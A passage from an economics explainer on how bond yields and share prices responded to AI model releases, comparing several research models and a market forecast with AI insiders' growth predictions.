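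The result is stronger for releases that looked like good news about AI progress. Around 17 of the releases, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shifted to an earlier date for the arrival of general AI. Yields fell around these releases, and such a result would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time with the shorter window and 4 percent of the time with the longer one. Around the other 13 releases, the forecast shifted to a later date and yields did not change significantly.

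The sample is still small, and 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Removing certain sets of two or three releases makes the good-news result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. The pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In standard interest-rate theory, yields should rise when investors expect faster growth. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by 1.5 points while AI was improving rapidly. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

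One possibility is that the gains go to only some people. Extra saving can then lower yields even as expected growth rises. This saving comes from worried workers in Maresca's model and from rich households in Caballero's.

Faster growth could also make it easier for the government to repay its debts, so lenders would accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

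Andrews and Farboodi could partly test whether only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would be equally useless after such an outcome, so a change in its chance alone should move both prices by the same proportion. At long maturities, ordinary bonds rose more in price, so something else must also have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

It also seems odd that yields did not rise after disappointing releases, but those releases may not have been very disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases and by 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones. Together, the results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show whether those investors expect it to make the average person richer.

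### What the prices of individual shares show

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear response to the same releases. New models may still have affected shares, because share prices vary so much that a typical effect of 1 or 2 percent would be hard to detect over 12 weeks.

Comparing groups of shares removes much of this variation. Borri and colleagues find that in the five days around major AI model releases, companies whose shares tend to rise with AI use outperformed the least exposed companies by 1.7 percentage points, or by 0.9 points after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The most exposed companies gained 0.6 points more a week over the whole period, and still gained 0.34 points more when release weeks are excluded. Investors seem to revise their views of who will benefit from AI continually, and somewhat faster when a new model appears.

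The gap in returns was 0.52 points a week when measured by use of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners, and 0.23 points when measured by use of open-weight models. Competition from open models could explain the difference by leaving less profit for shareholders, but the data come from a service popular with developers and may not represent all AI use.

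After ChatGPT's release, shares in the companies whose work generative AI could affect most gained about 5 percent relative to shares in the least affected companies, according to a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang that Borri and colleagues cite. Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab (2026) use the link between companies' share prices and an index of AI shares to infer how much investors expect AI to raise productivity in software engineering.

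Inferring productivity gains from share prices requires an assumption about who keeps the gains. If AI saves a company $100 in programming costs and competition forces it to pass $80 on to customers, shareholders gain only $20, so the share price reflects only a fifth of the productivity gain. Comparisons between companies also cannot show whether the whole market has gained, because one group may have risen at another's expense.

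### Have prices run ahead of AI?

In the November forecast that Ma reports, Redwood expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10 percent in 2028. It expects share prices to fall earlier, as investors anticipate the decline. In the forecast, the S&P 500 ends 2027 about 12 percent below its early November 2026 level and 17 percent below its October peak, and technology-heavy indexes fall much further.

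Redwood expects the economy to suffer much less than share prices, without a major downturn. A 10 percent drop in AI investment would take about 0.1 percent off US GDP, and the fall in share prices would also reduce consumer spending. AI would still raise US productivity by about 1 percent a year for several years. Share prices have fallen during successful technological changes before.

Forecasts of when share prices will fall deserve little confidence, even when the reasoning is good. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that after an industry's shares have risen sharply, they are more likely to crash but do not necessarily earn lower returns on average. An investor who sells after every steep rise will avoid some crashes but miss some large gains.

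Wang and Chen look at each part of the AI industry separately and find the strongest support for prices among the large chip makers. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter in early 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Wang and Chen see more signs of a bubble in privately owned model developers, applications that make little profit and speculative data-centre projects.

Index investors can take only limited comfort from these distinctions, because the parts of the industry depend on one another. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital spending. If model developers could not pay for their data centres, the profitable chip makers would lose orders too.

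In Caballero's model, an overvaluation can also finance AI capital that stays in use after prices fall. This happens only if investors are mistaken. With accurate expectations, they would never pay enough to move the economy from a little AI capital to a lot, because their returns during the transition would be too low.

Overoptimism fades as the extra returns fail to appear. Share prices then fall gradually if companies have already built enough, and crash if they have not. Modest optimism that lasts can therefore achieve more than strong optimism that fades quickly.

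In Caballero's model, investors who pay too much for capital can lose money even if the boom succeeds. The value of capital relative to its building cost is the same in both long-run states, so a higher price is always temporary. Someone who pays $150 for a share of equipment normally worth $100 loses a third when the price returns to normal, apart from any income received in the meantime. Workers earn no less than before even if the boom fails. The model is an illustration, and Caballero does not estimate how much AI capital would be enough or how close the economy was to that point in 2026.

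### Why markets seem to expect less than AI insiders

AI executives predict much faster growth than these market prices appear to imply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and recently expected it by roughly 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers producing $175,000 each, or $52 trillion a year, well above current US output. For that, AI productivity would have to jump by a factor of 2.7 about three more times, one more jump than in the singularity scenario. Elon Musk has predicted that the economy will probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12 to 15 percent a year.

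If everyone in the bond market agreed with Musk and expected to share in the gains, the interest-rate formula that Chow and colleagues use would put real yields over those years at 13 to 16 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of immediate and lasting 10 percent growth would put the 30-year yield at about 5.1 percent, compared with the actual yield of 2.7 percent in May. Share prices are consistent with more optimism than bond yields suggest, but can also be explained without it.

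Investors may be right. They could even agree with the insiders about the technology, since Metaculus forecasters in March 2026 also expected general AI to arrive around 2028. But like many of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, investors may expect very capable AI to add only modestly to growth.

If investors give a boom a small but reasonable chance, its arrival would still surprise them. The size of the surprise depends on what is already in the price. Take the 20-year boom with growth of 10 percent a year, which raises share prices by 46 percent if people willingly postpone consumption (an elasticity of 1.5) and lowers them by about 52 percent if they do not (an elasticity of 0.5):

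| Chance of the boom already in prices | Immediate change, elasticity of 1.5 | Immediate change, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | −52% |
| 10% | +40% | −49% |
| 50% | +19% | −35% |
| Certain | None | None |

These price changes occur on the day investors become sure of the boom. Afterwards, shareholders earn the higher yearly returns that come with faster growth, whether prices first rose or fell.

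Markets may also be slow to adjust. An investor who expected a boom could bet against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.7 to 5.1 percent, a bond that makes one payment in 30 years would lose half its value. But the bet might take years to pay off, and yields could fall first, as they did around the releases that brought good news about AI. A professional investor could lose clients long before being proved right, so even a large mistake in prices could last. In that case, people who hold shares today would experience almost the whole adjustment when it came, as in the top row of the table.

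Share prices may also reflect both investors' hope of great profits and their fear of catastrophe. If investors feared a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction and AGI then proved safe, share prices would rise by 50 percent, assuming an elasticity of one, even if profits stayed the same. The average return across all possible futures would be much lower, because it includes futures in which extinction leaves investors with nothing.

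This can explain why share prices are not higher, but not why bond yields are low, since expected growth and the risk of extinction both push yields up. Fear of a disaster that people would survive, or of losing their jobs to machines, would push yields down. If that is why yields are low, they are poor evidence against rapid growth. Shareholders could then earn 20 percent or more a year, as in Maresca's model, in a boom that bond yields hardly seem to reflect.

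If Redwood is right that share prices have risen too far, the arrival of AGI might not help shareholders. Suppose share prices assume that AI will triple listed companies' profits, but it only doubles them because customers and private firms receive the rest of the gains. If the ratio of share prices to expected profits stays the same, share prices fall by a third even though profits have doubled.
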